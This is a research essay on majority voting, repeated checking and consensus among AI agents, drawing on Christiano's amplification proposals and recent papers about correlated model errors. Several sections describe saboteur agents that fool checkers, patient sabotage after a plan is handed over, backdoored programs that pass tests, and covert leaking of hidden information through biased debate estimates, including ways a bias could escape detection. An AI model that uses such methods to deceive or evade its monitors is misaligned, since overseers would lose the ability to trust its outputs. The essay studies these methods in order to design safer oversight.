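"Trying again until it passes" can mean two different procedures. A group can check the same proposal repeatedly and add up the verdicts, which raises the odds that the accepted proposal is good. Or it can draw a new proposal after each rejection and accept the first that passes. The odds that this proposal is good are then Λ times the starting odds, the same as after a single check, however many proposals the group draws.

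In the running example, drawing proposals until one passes a single check gives a good proposal 93.1% of the time, largely because 90% were good to begin with. The same method does much worse when good proposals are rare. Suppose only 1% are good, and a strong checker accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so eleven of every twelve that pass are bad.

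| Proposals the group may draw | Returns a good proposal | Returns a bad proposal | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 62.4% | 31.9% |
| No limit | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |

Making more attempts produces more good results, but it adds even more bad results that pass the check. A test that counted only successes would miss the bad ones and show steady progress. Repeating the check on each proposal fixes this. With Λ = 9, 98.5% of the proposals that pass four independent checks are good, and 99.8% of those that pass five are good.

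Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about programs that a model writes and rewrites until they pass a set of tests. If the tests miss some faults, they limit accuracy however much computing is used. When the researchers penalised wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The value given by Iyengar's formula for the same procedure never falls as attempts increase, because the formula counts both a wrong answer and no answer as failures. In Christiano's setting, a wrong answer should be penalised more than no answer, since a bad agent's action can do far more harm than no action.

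*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a model's accuracy under automatic grading with its accuracy under manual checking. The gap persisted however many solutions the model sampled, and it was wider on harder problems. The odds rule predicts a wider gap on harder problems because good proposals are scarcer, but these problems may also be harder to check.

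Repeated checking and resampling are easy to confuse because most systems do some of each, and because careless repeated checking behaves like resampling. Lu describes a checker that accepts a bad candidate a quarter of the time. If a candidate needs only one acceptance in three checks, the bad candidate passes 37 times out of 64, or 58%. A developer who reruns a flaky test until it passes is using this rule. If the candidate needs a majority of the three checks, the bad one passes 16% of the time.

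Checking can lower the success rate when rejected proposals aren't replaced. Iyengar found that an AI agent with one attempt solved 32.5% of the problems on a benchmark of software repairs. When a checker filtered that single attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second try. A group that checks strictly therefore needs new proposals to replace the rejected ones. If each replacement comes from a freshly drawn agent, the starting odds stay at 9 to 1. If the same bad agent can resubmit after each rejection, even the sequential test that accepts only 0.67% of bad proposals will accept a bad one after about 150 tries on average.

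### What the proofs assume

These formal results are recent and mostly come from preprints. Aksu, Iyengar and Lu each wrote alone. Lu credits OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding system, with help in developing and checking proofs, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, which has five authors, also used AI for proof search. That is little reason to doubt the odds rule, which takes three lines to prove, but the broader claims need more care. In the abstract, Aksu claims reliability "at logarithmic cost" whenever Λ is above 1. That holds for the number of checks a proposal must survive under unanimity, but the total work includes the good proposals that the checks reject. Aksu's formula for total work grows as a power of the target unless the checker accepts every good proposal. The sequential test keeps the average work logarithmic.

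All the formulas for the number of checks needed also assume that *a* and *f* are the same for every proposal of a given quality, but real checkers' rates vary with the task. Iyengar used average acceptance rates to predict the gain from nine judge calls on GPQA. With 64 candidates, the forecast was 10 percentage points, but the true gain was 4.8. The judges' acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect answers varied with the question's difficulty, which the averages hid. Forecasts that used each question's own rates came within 0.2 points of the true gain.

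An adversary is the hardest case for a fixed *f*. *f* has to be the rate for the most convincing bad proposal, as with *g* in the nested vote, and Aksu proves that the odds rule still holds with *f* set this way. If a saboteur can make its proposals pass as often as good ones, Λ is 1 and further checks add nothing. Suppose instead that the saboteur only raises its proposals' acceptance rate from 40% to 55%, while good ones still pass 60% of the time. The checker still has an advantage, and the sequential test still works in principle, but the average number of checks for a good proposal rises from 58 to about 925.

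## What happens when the agents make the same mistakes?

The odds rule and most of the vote formulas hold only if one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Two readers questioned this in the comments on Christiano's post. One asked whether the scheme relies on independent results, since combining three identical agents gains nothing. The other pointed out that if an agent is very likely to fail on certain questions, a vote among copies makes failure there even more likely, just as it does with machines that are wrong more than half the time.

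Christiano agreed that the scheme needs independence. He pointed to his requirement that a benign policy be benign on every input, which leaves rare bad inputs to security amplification. The reader who had raised the point about difficult questions had already thought of that answer, but was puzzled about where the chance of failure comes from if no input makes the agent go bad.

One possible source of randomness is training. If 1% of training runs produced a saboteur, an agent from a randomly chosen run would have a 1% chance of being bad, whatever the question. The three voters would then have to come from separate runs, because copies of one trained model would be all good or all bad. The other obvious source is the random sampling a language model uses to choose its words, which can make its answers differ between attempts. But then the chance of a bad answer will usually depend on the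 question, so the same objection applies.

### Which questions a large committee gets wrong

Let p(x) be the chance that an agent answers question x wrongly, and suppose that the agents err independently on any given question. In a very large committee, the share of wrong votes on question x will be close to p(x), so the majority is almost always wrong when p(x) is above one half and almost always right when it is below. The committee's failure rate is the share of questions with p(x) above one half, whereas a single agent's failure rate is the average of p(x) across questions.

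These two numbers can be far apart in either direction. The table compares four agents that each fail on 1% of yes-or-no questions overall.

| Where the agent fails | Three votes | 101 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every question | 0.03% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 40% of the time on one question in 40, never on others | 0.88% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 60% of the time on one question in 60, never on others | 1.08% | 1.63% | 1.67% |
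| 90% of the time on one question in 90, never on others | 1.08% | 1.11% | 1.11% |

An ordinary accuracy test would give all four agents the same score. To find out whether voting will help, a tester has to ask each question many times and record how often the agent gets it wrong. Even then, the results cover only the questions tested. An attacker who can choose what the agents see will look for the questions in the last two rows, so the agents get little protection from those questions being rare in normal use.

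### The magic phrase

Christiano therefore proposed to measure security by how hard it is to find an input on which a policy behaves badly, rather than by how common such inputs are. Security amplification combines many calls to a policy into a new policy whose bad inputs are harder to find. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty, for example by doubling the time an attacker needs, rather than adding an hour. Like reliability amplification, this needs a decent starting policy, because it probably can't fix one that fails on many random inputs.

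One of Christiano's examples is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Every copy has the same flaw, so voting among them doesn't help. A much more capable system might discover the phrase and avoid it, but he didn't count that as a solution. He wanted a method that protects against undiscovered flaws, even when the attackers are smarter than the defenders.

He proposed meta-execution, in which no copy of the agent looks at the whole input. One copy might learn only that it has a message made up of a list of words. Other copies each hold a single word and answer questions about it, and others combine the answers into a description of what the message means. The system could then understand the message without any copy reading those three words in a row. The copies would also behave partly at random, which would make it hard for an attacker to steer them into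 producing a particular unusual phrase. Instead of just typing the phrase, the attacker would have to engineer a situation in which the copies came up with it themselves.

The phrase could still turn up by accident in a long computation, but only occasionally, and Christiano hoped that reliability amplification could remove these remaining failures. In terms of the table, meta-execution would have to bring p(x) well below one half on every input that an attacker can find, and voting could then correct the remaining errors.

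He warned that breaking a message into words gives no protection against a persuasive but unsound argument, because some agent eventually has to judge it, and that it wouldn't remove flaws introduced by training. He thought it would be hard to tell whether meta-execution made a system more secure, and he considered it an open question whether it could work at all without losing alignment. He later added a note to the proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work. So failures that depend on the input have no complete remedy. How much this matters depends on how often real agents fail on the same questions.

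### How many independent agents is a committee worth?

For agents that estimate a number and average their answers, there is a simple way to count. Suppose that each of n agents has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. For independent agents it would be σ²/n, so the committee is worth only

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No committee is worth more than 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

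Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions and recorded how many orders of magnitude each answer was off. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the question and a part that varied between those answers.

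The varying parts of the agents' errors were almost uncorrelated, so for any given question the agents behaved like independent draws. But the common part accounted for about 91% of the variance in the typical model, which makes a team of thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents. Teams of thirty reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7%. If the agents' answers had also been centred on the true answer to each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the team members' answers by 93% but left the common error essentially unchanged.

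Most of these models were small, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better on such questions. Still, the experiment illustrates that thirty independent samples from the same model cluster around that model's own answer, which may be wrong.

### The error floor for votes

Yes-or-no votes need a different formula, because a majority can correct a minority's mistakes completely. The usual model gives each agent a hidden score

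Z = √ρ·U + √(1−ρ)·ξ,

where U is a random number common to all agents and ξ is a separate random number for each. Both follow the standard normal distribution. U stands for how misleading the question is, and ξ for the individual agent's luck. An agent errs when its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that each agent errs with probability α. The number ρ is called the latent correlation.

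For any given value of U the agents err independently, so a very large committee is wrong exactly when a member's chance of error is above one half. That happens when √ρ·U is below the threshold. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, the committee's failure rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√ρ).

When agents' errors are correlated, adding more agents to a majority vote cannot reduce the failure rate below a certain floor. For agents that each err 10% of the time with a latent correlation of 0.5, the floor is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(0.9)/√0.5) = Φ(−1.81), or about 3.5%. Three such agents fail 6.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three independent agents with the same accuracy. The floor would be 0.2% with a latent correlation of 0.2 and 7.6% with a correlation of 0.8.

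A more sophisticated way of counting the votes doesn't lower the error floor. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived the same limit for the best possible rule that uses only the agents' votes, when true and false statements are equally common. If 60% of a huge committee judges a false statement true, the votes look the same as when 60% judges a true statement true, so no rule can tell the two cases apart from the votes alone.

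The latent correlation is larger than the ordinary correlation between the agents' mistakes. With α at 10% and a latent correlation of 0.5, the ordinary correlation is 0.25, and when one agent is wrong, another is wrong 32% of the time instead of 10%. Using the ordinary correlation in the formula by mistake would give a floor of 0.5%, about a seventh of the correct figure.

The model also applies to Christiano's groups of three if being a bad agent is treated as the error. When α is 1% and agents are drawn independently, 0.03% of groups contain two or more bad agents. With a latent correlation of 0.5, about 0.32% do. The vote fails in those groups, so at that correlation it could cut the failure rate by a factor of at most about three, even if aligned agents always recognised a bad proposal.

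### When unanimous approval is a bad sign

Correlated errors change which voting rule is best. Li and Hai (2026) point out in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that agents' errors may be more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, and that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote.

Suppose each checker accepts a good proposal 80% of the time, independently of the others. One in ten bad proposals fools every checker, and each checker accepts the rest 20% of the time. With five checkers, exactly four acceptances are about 71 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. Five acceptances are only about 3.3 times as likely, because the bad proposals that fool every checker always get five. With twelve checkers, unanimous approval is more likely for a bad proposal than for a good one.

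Shared mistakes undermine the rule of requiring twelve acceptances in a row, which looked safe, if wasteful, when the checks were independent. If even 5% of bad proposals fool every checker, unanimous acceptance can't multiply the odds that a proposal is good by more than 20. If those odds start at 9 to 1, they can't rise above 180 to 1, so at most about 99.4% of accepted proposals will be good, however many checks the group requires.

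### How correlated are real models?

Li and Hai used 28 language models to measure latent correlations. The models judged 1,557 items in four areas: whether evidence supported a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, whether a program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a popular misconception. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Three of the four runs used a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

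For repeated runs of the same model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three runs barely reduced the loss, which penalises wrong decisions. This counts against Christiano's proposal in its simplest form, in which the voters are copies of one agent. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Li and Hai calculated that an unlimited committee of agents that are each right 80% of the time, with correlations in the range they measured, would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one such agent. Two committees of equally accurate models can therefore perform very differently.

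Errors are also more correlated among better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any direct connection between the models. If this pattern continues, each new generation of models will make fewer mistakes, but voting will remove a smaller share of them.

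Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, though this overstates the agreement if the average includes questions that only one model missed. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

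Majority voting did better than the average model but worse than the best one, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help depends on the comparison. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and voting removed more than a third of the average model's errors. It did worse than the best model partly because it counted every model's vote equally, including those of models that were right less than 60% of the time. In Christiano's scheme all the agents come from the same distribution, so there is no best model to choose, and the average model is the fairer comparison. But his agents would also resemble one another much more than 15 models from a dozen developers do.

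### Why comparing agents in pairs isn't enough

The measurements of correlation mostly compare two models at a time, but the result of a vote among many agents also depends on how often larger groups fail together. The table shows two possible trios of agents, tested on 100 questions.

| | Trio A | Trio B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each agent gets wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Questions any given pair both get wrong | 2 | 2 |
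| Questions all three get wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Questions the majority gets wrong | 2 | 6 |

In trio A, all three agents are wrong on the same two questions. In trio B, each pair of agents is wrong together on a different two. Comparing the agents two at a time gives the same results for both trios, but the majority in trio B makes three times as many mistakes. However, every question has at least one agent in trio B who answers it correctly, so a checker that could recognise the right answer would get a perfect score from trio B but not from trio A.

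In *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. He had answers from every model on 330 problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). No vote or selection among their answers could have solved those 17. Chen then estimated the latent correlation for every pair of models and calculated how often all 67 should fail together. This predicted a rate of 2.3%, and a simpler version with a single average correlation predicted 2.1%.

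With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but the predictions lie below that range. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of models, from nothing for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen attributes this to some problems that every model gets wrong. If 3% of problems are like this, the chance that a whole pool fails never drops below 3%, whereas in the standard model it keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. We can't tell how many such problems there are from estimates based on pairs of models.

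Turkmen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the standard model. They asked 12 AI models to judge whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct, found an average latent correlation of 0.55, and reported that the standard model predicted the number of simultaneous errors well. The two findings are compatible, since the gap is small for small pools and the tasks were very different. The standard model may be good enough for a committee of five or ten, but it looks less trustworthy for the hundreds of votes that a strict reliability target would need.

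A mistake in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed a question, and a few such mistakes would noticeably change a count of 17. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own benchmark for this and flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, though removing them made little difference to the models' shared errors. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

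How often every model fails also depends on the format of the question. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found that at least one of the 52 models he compared was always right. When he removed the options and had the models write their own answers, 10 of 79 questions had no correct answer from any model. With four options, some of the 52 models will probably pick the right one by luck, which raises the score of a perfect selector without helping a real one. Agents that plan a project or repair a program write their own answers, so 10 in 79 is probably the more relevant figure.

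### An old result about software

Software engineers tested the same assumption forty years ago. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), N-version programming dates from 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, so the method mostly interested people who built safety-critical systems. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and programmers are experimenting with the method again.

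The method works if independently developed programs also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 separately written versions of one program. Jack Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, recounts that each version went through a million automated tests, and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, though only for the particular problem they had set.

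The programmers hadn't copied one another. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) explains the result by differences in difficulty, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. If p(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, the chance that two versions both fail is the average of p(x)². This is larger than the square of the average p(x) unless p(x) is the same for every input. Two copies of the agent that fails 90% of the time on one question in 90 are both wrong 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

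Littlewood and Rushby think it is unfair to treat the experiment as proof that different versions are useless, as engineers sometimes did. Airbus flight control systems use independently designed software, and had accumulated an enormous amount of flying time with apparently no critical failure where there was a second design. Knight and Leveson's own experiments showed that the gain from using different versions can be considerable on average. But multiplying the failure rates of two versions does not give the failure rate of the pair, and the gain for a particular system is very hard to estimate in advance.

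### What has helped, and by how much

Mixing different models is the most common suggestion, and it has produced small gains. Turkmen and colleagues chose committees by how much new information each model added to those already chosen. Their best committee of five was wrong on 16.3% of the medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which were close relatives from OpenAI. Another rule also started from the most accurate model, but weighed each further model's accuracy against how much its answers overlapped with those of the models already chosen. Its committee did worse than both, at about 17.3%, because the penalty for overlap let in weak models.

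Chen found the same trade-off. In 455 groups of three models that he didn't match for accuracy, the majority was on average 10 percentage points worse than the group's best member on harder questions. When he matched the models for accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The mixed group was ahead in all 60 ways he split the data, but its lead shrank to 2 points on the mathematics problems, where it could have been due to chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies of each one, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best team of copies.

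Adjusting the voting rule has helped more than changing who votes. Li and Hai estimated each model's acceptance rates on half of the items, used them to choose how many approvals a committee should require, and tested that choice on the other half. Their measure of loss allowed accepting a bad item to be more or less serious than rejecting a good one. Simple majorities had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold as if errors were independent lowered it to 52.50, and allowing for correlations lowered it to 50.77, so about four fifths of the improvement came without accounting for correlations. Like the sequential test, this method needs items of known quality.

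Other adjustments have done little. In the Fermi experiments, raising the temperature changed the team's error by at most about 1%. A correction learned from questions with known answers removed the models' overall tendency to overestimate, but not their errors on individual questions. For intuitions that an agent can't break into steps, Christiano suggested asking about random variants of the question, with many details changed. This addresses a flaw that depends on one particular wording, but not a false belief that persists however the question is worded.

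Giving agents different information should help more, at least where the mistakes come from ignorance. Several of the hardest questions on Colombian law depended on a document that the models didn't have or on a recent court ruling, and a larger committee would still lack both. Manrique and colleagues recommend grounding answers in legal sources, but they tested their models without internet access or tools, so they didn't measure the gain. They cite American research in which legal search tools that retrieve documents still answered 17% to 33% of queries incorrectly. Agents that all retrieve the same misleading document would also share a new mistake.

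Littlewood and Rushby describe a remedy that doesn't need independent failures. It came out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one is software with about 100,000 lines of code, and it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

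Suppose the main system fails on a given demand with probability A, and the backup has a design fault with probability B. A backup with no fault never fails, and the cautious assumption is that a faulty one fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail is then at most A × B. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes up, so a hard demand can't raise both probabilities. If A is one in a thousand and the assessors put B at one in a hundred, the bound is one in 100,000. The two numbers are still difficult to justify, since doubts about one may be connected with doubts about the other. Having both systems can also cause more unnecessary shutdowns, because either can shut down the reactor alone.

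For AI agents, the counterpart would be a short program that blocks certain actions, such as payments above a fixed amount, however the agents vote. If people can prove the program correct, it will block those actions even if the agents share many mistakes or one of them is a saboteur. But such a program can prevent only harms that a simple rule can define. Nobody has a short, provable rule for whether a research plan is sound or whether a program does what its users wanted, and Christiano needed the vote for those judgements.

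## Can agents agree when many answers are good?

Christiano used a small example to show why voting is harder when many answers are good. An agent picks at random from 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad, so it fails 1% of the time. If copies with good answers cannot agree with one another at all, there may be no way to tell the bad answer from the good ones, and no procedure can get the failure rate below 1%.

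To see why, suppose that each agent can report its own answer but can't judge anyone else's. All 100 answers, including the bad one, are equally likely to come up. Even a tally of a million reports would look the same whichever answer was bad, so any answer the group returns still has a 1% chance of being the bad one.

Unlike working circuits, three of these agents give three different answers 97% of the time, so a majority vote usually has no winner. When two agents match, they match on the bad answer 1% of the time. A larger group produces more matches, but which answer gets the most votes depends on chance.

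Counting votes can make things worse. Suppose 95% of agents choose evenly among 95 good answers, and the other 5% are saboteurs that all give the same bad one. In a group of 1,000, the bad answer gets about 50 votes and each good answer gets about 10, so the bad answer almost always wins.

### Approving an answer one would not have given

The 1% limit disappears if agents can recognise a good answer they wouldn't have given themselves. If they approve all 99 good answers and reject the bad one unless they proposed it, the vote fails only when two of the three agents propose the bad answer, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Imperfect judgement also helps. The odds that an answer is good start at 99 to 1, so with the weak checker whose acceptances each multiply the odds by 1.5, six more acceptances than rejections bring the failure rate below 0.1%.

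Some systems sort equivalent answers into groups and pick the largest group, so they don't have to judge quality. They might group two programs that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs, or two mathematical answers that simplify to the same expression. For plans, they can ask a language model whether two are equivalent. Suppose the 99 good answers fall into three groups of 33 and the bad answer is on its own. If ties are broken at random, the failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.7% with three agents and to about one in a million with fifteen.

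Those figures assume perfect sorting. If the sorter splits a family into many small groups, the votes scatter again, and in the extreme case the failure rate goes back to 1%. Putting the bad answer in with good ones is more dangerous. A family that wrongly includes it has 34 of the 100 answers, so it always wins a very large vote. If the group then uses a random member of that family, it picks the bad answer one time in 34, or 2.9% of the time, which is nearly triple the original 1%.

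A saboteur can aim for this. A program with a back door triggered by one secret input behaves like a program without one on every ordinary test, so the two end up in the same group. Someone still has to check the particular program that the agents are about to use.

Sorting answers by comparing pairs can also merge families that should stay separate. If 99 answers come from three equal families, 3,267 pairs of them belong to different families. A sorter that wrongly calls 1% of these pairs equivalent creates about 33 false links. If any one link is enough to merge two groups, the three families almost certainly become one. Comparing each answer with a single typical member of each group takes far fewer comparisons, but the result then depends on which member the sorter treats as typical.

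Consensus sampling needs no groups, only enough overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Kalai and colleagues proved that with two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the probability that the algorithm returns no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 35% after ten rounds. But the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas, which is little help with a research plan. A later variant, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also tries to identify and exclude models that are unsafe for a given task.

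### Committing to one agent's plan

The problem gets harder when the agents must make a sequence of decisions. Christiano considered a task in which the best policy is to form a vision of how to proceed and then follow it. Three aligned agents may form different visions and propose different first actions. A vote picks one action, and the group then depends on the agent that proposed it. If that agent fails, the other two don't have the vision they need to carry on.

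A patient saboteur can exploit this. It proposes a good first action, wins the vote as often as any other agent, and does harm later, when no other agent understands the plan well enough to object. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, the agent that the vote puts in charge also has a 1% chance of being bad, so the vote doesn't reduce the risk.

Christiano's remedy is for the agents to build a "consensus" state together. An agent's private state is what it has worked out and relies on, such as its plan and the reasons for it. He required that for any private state one agent could generate, the group be able to develop a shared state that serves the same purpose. Then if one agent fails, the others can continue from the shared state, and each later step becomes an ordinary vote among agents that all understand the plan.

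He also allowed a weaker version, in which only two agents share a state and the third arbitrates if they later disagree. Suppose exactly one of the three is bad. If the arbitrator is the bad agent, it can only choose between two aligned agents' proposals. If the bad agent is one of the pair, which happens two thirds of the time, the arbitrator backs it with probability ½ − *g*. The group therefore fails with probability (2/3)(½ − *g*), the same as under the lottery rule for single decisions.

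This assumes that the arbitrator's first verdict is final and that the losing agent drops out. Otherwise a bad agent could start a new dispute at every step and would need to win only once. With *g* = 0.25 and independent verdicts, it would win at least one of ten disputes 94% of the time.

### What it takes to continue someone else's design

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it, with access to the full program text and documentation. In several major cases, B ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity.

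Group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible but no longer worked as A had intended.

Group B couldn't continue the design from the program and its documentation, so these were not a consensus state in Christiano's sense. Group A had one, since its members could judge a proposal that none of them had made. According to *Holding A Theory*, programmers who work with language models will recognise the kind of friction that Naur described.

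In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents continue each other's work. They interrupted a strong model partway through a programming task and had a weaker model from the same company finish it. The weaker model always kept the code edits, but the researchers varied how much of the stronger model's reasoning and actions it was given. They also had a strong model take over from a weak one.

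| Share of tasks solved | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model starts, weak model finishes with edits only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Strong model starts, weak model finishes with edits and full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Weak model starts, strong model finishes with edits only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Weak model starts, strong model finishes with edits and full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |

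The record of a strong model's work contains something useful that its code doesn't, which fits Naur's account. But the record of a weak model's work hindered strong models. They did better without any of the weak model's work, solving 79.2% and 83.7% of the tasks in the bottom two rows alone. Christiano's agents would be closer in ability than these pairs, but the results suggest a risk for him too. A saboteur that helps to write the shared state could mislead the others more effectively than a weak model does by accident. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether 15 open-weight models could recover from misleading steps inserted into their reasoning, and concluded that optimising for benchmarks doesn't account for such abilities.

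Writing the state down also loses information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, one agent played eight lives in a world and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Across six models, the notes lost 19% to 48% of what a model gained from its history, even though 300 characters were enough to state all the rules.

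A new agent that received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents didn't cause the loss. Most of it came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writers could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. Agents that want to share a plan should keep the whole record and rewrite their summary from it each time. Liu's agents had no reason to deceive one another, so the experiment doesn't measure what a saboteur could do with a note.

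The shared state has to record the choices that the group can't reopen and the work that remains, as well as the plan. In an example from *Do Not Restart* (2026), an agent has paid an invoice that the user confirmed, but hasn't yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again will pay twice, and one that chooses a different invoice will override the user's choice.

### Harm from answers that pass

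Even if agents can recognise every good answer, a bad agent can choose among them. In Christiano's example, it can propose whichever of the 99 good answers best serves its own aims, and every honest voter will approve. If voters approve all three proposals and the group draws one at random, bad agents choose the final answer in 1% of decisions. Bad agents with unrelated aims might achieve little this way, but copies of the same model could pursue the same aim over thousands of decisions.

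Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) formalised this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, an agent has a task objective, which the procedure is supposed to reward, and a latent objective, which is some other effect the agent wants. A strategy is task-admissible if its expected performance on the task stays above a set threshold. When many strategies are admissible, the agent can pick the one that does most for its latent objective.

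Holland and colleagues use the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. An agent can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that subtly points to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict, but also learns or comes to believe something about a question nobody asked. They measure this disclosure as the number of bits of information about the hidden question in what the judge sees of the debate, beyond what the task itself reveals, and they count it whether or not the judge notices.

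Their proof uses an existing debate protocol in which one agent reconstructs a long computation bit by bit. In each round, the agent estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, and an opponent can challenge the estimate before a judge. To leak a hidden yes-or-no fact, the agent adds a small bias Δ to every estimate if the fact is true and subtracts it if it is false. The opponent makes its own estimates from random samples, so it can't object to every small difference.

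The permitted bias depends on a number *d*, which is 150 times a measure of how much small errors in the steps can change the computation's result. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the agent's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what an unbiased computation would give. Meanwhile, over T rounds, the disclosure grows at least in proportion to

*h* × min(1, Δ²T),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact, in bits. For a fixed bias, the disclosure grows in proportion to the number of rounds until most of the secret may be out. (The discussion of the results gives the rate as ΔT, but the theorem and its proof have Δ²T.)

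With *d* at its minimum of 150, the bias must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until about 5.8 million rounds. That is a very slow leak, although each round covers only one bit of the computation. Agents that argue in ordinary language have much more freedom to choose and order their evidence, so they could probably disclose far more per round, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

A correct answer can leak information even when the search is unbiased. Holland and colleagues describe a search through a list for any marked entry, where one half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. A program that looks at random entries until it finds a marked one always returns a correct answer, and 75% of the time that answer is in the half with more marked entries, so someone who sees only the answer can guess which half has more. An agent that can choose where to look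 first can also send a message of its own through its answer.

Their proposed remedy also lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last W rounds, with signs kept, instead of only judging each estimate separately. Random errors mostly cancel in this average, which leaves any steady bias visible. With this challenge available, an agent with no bias still wins a true case at least 60% of the time, while one with a bias of at least 1/(*d*√W) wins less than 1% of the time.

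This guarantee covers no biases below 1/(16*d*) unless the window is longer than 256 rounds. The judge also has to do more work, because it needs new samples for every round in the window. Smaller biases still get through. It seems that a bias that alternates between rounds would too, since it would average out to zero for the opponent but anyone who knew the pattern could still read it. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep the debate free of hidden information.

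### Taking the choice away

Another approach is to prevent the agent from choosing among good answers. An agent free to pick any of 99 good answers can convey log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, with each one, so eleven answers could carry a 20-digit credit card number. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling against a similar trick, hiding such numbers in ordinary-looking images from one of three sources. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such images in 30 trials, and with four rounds it always found an acceptable image.

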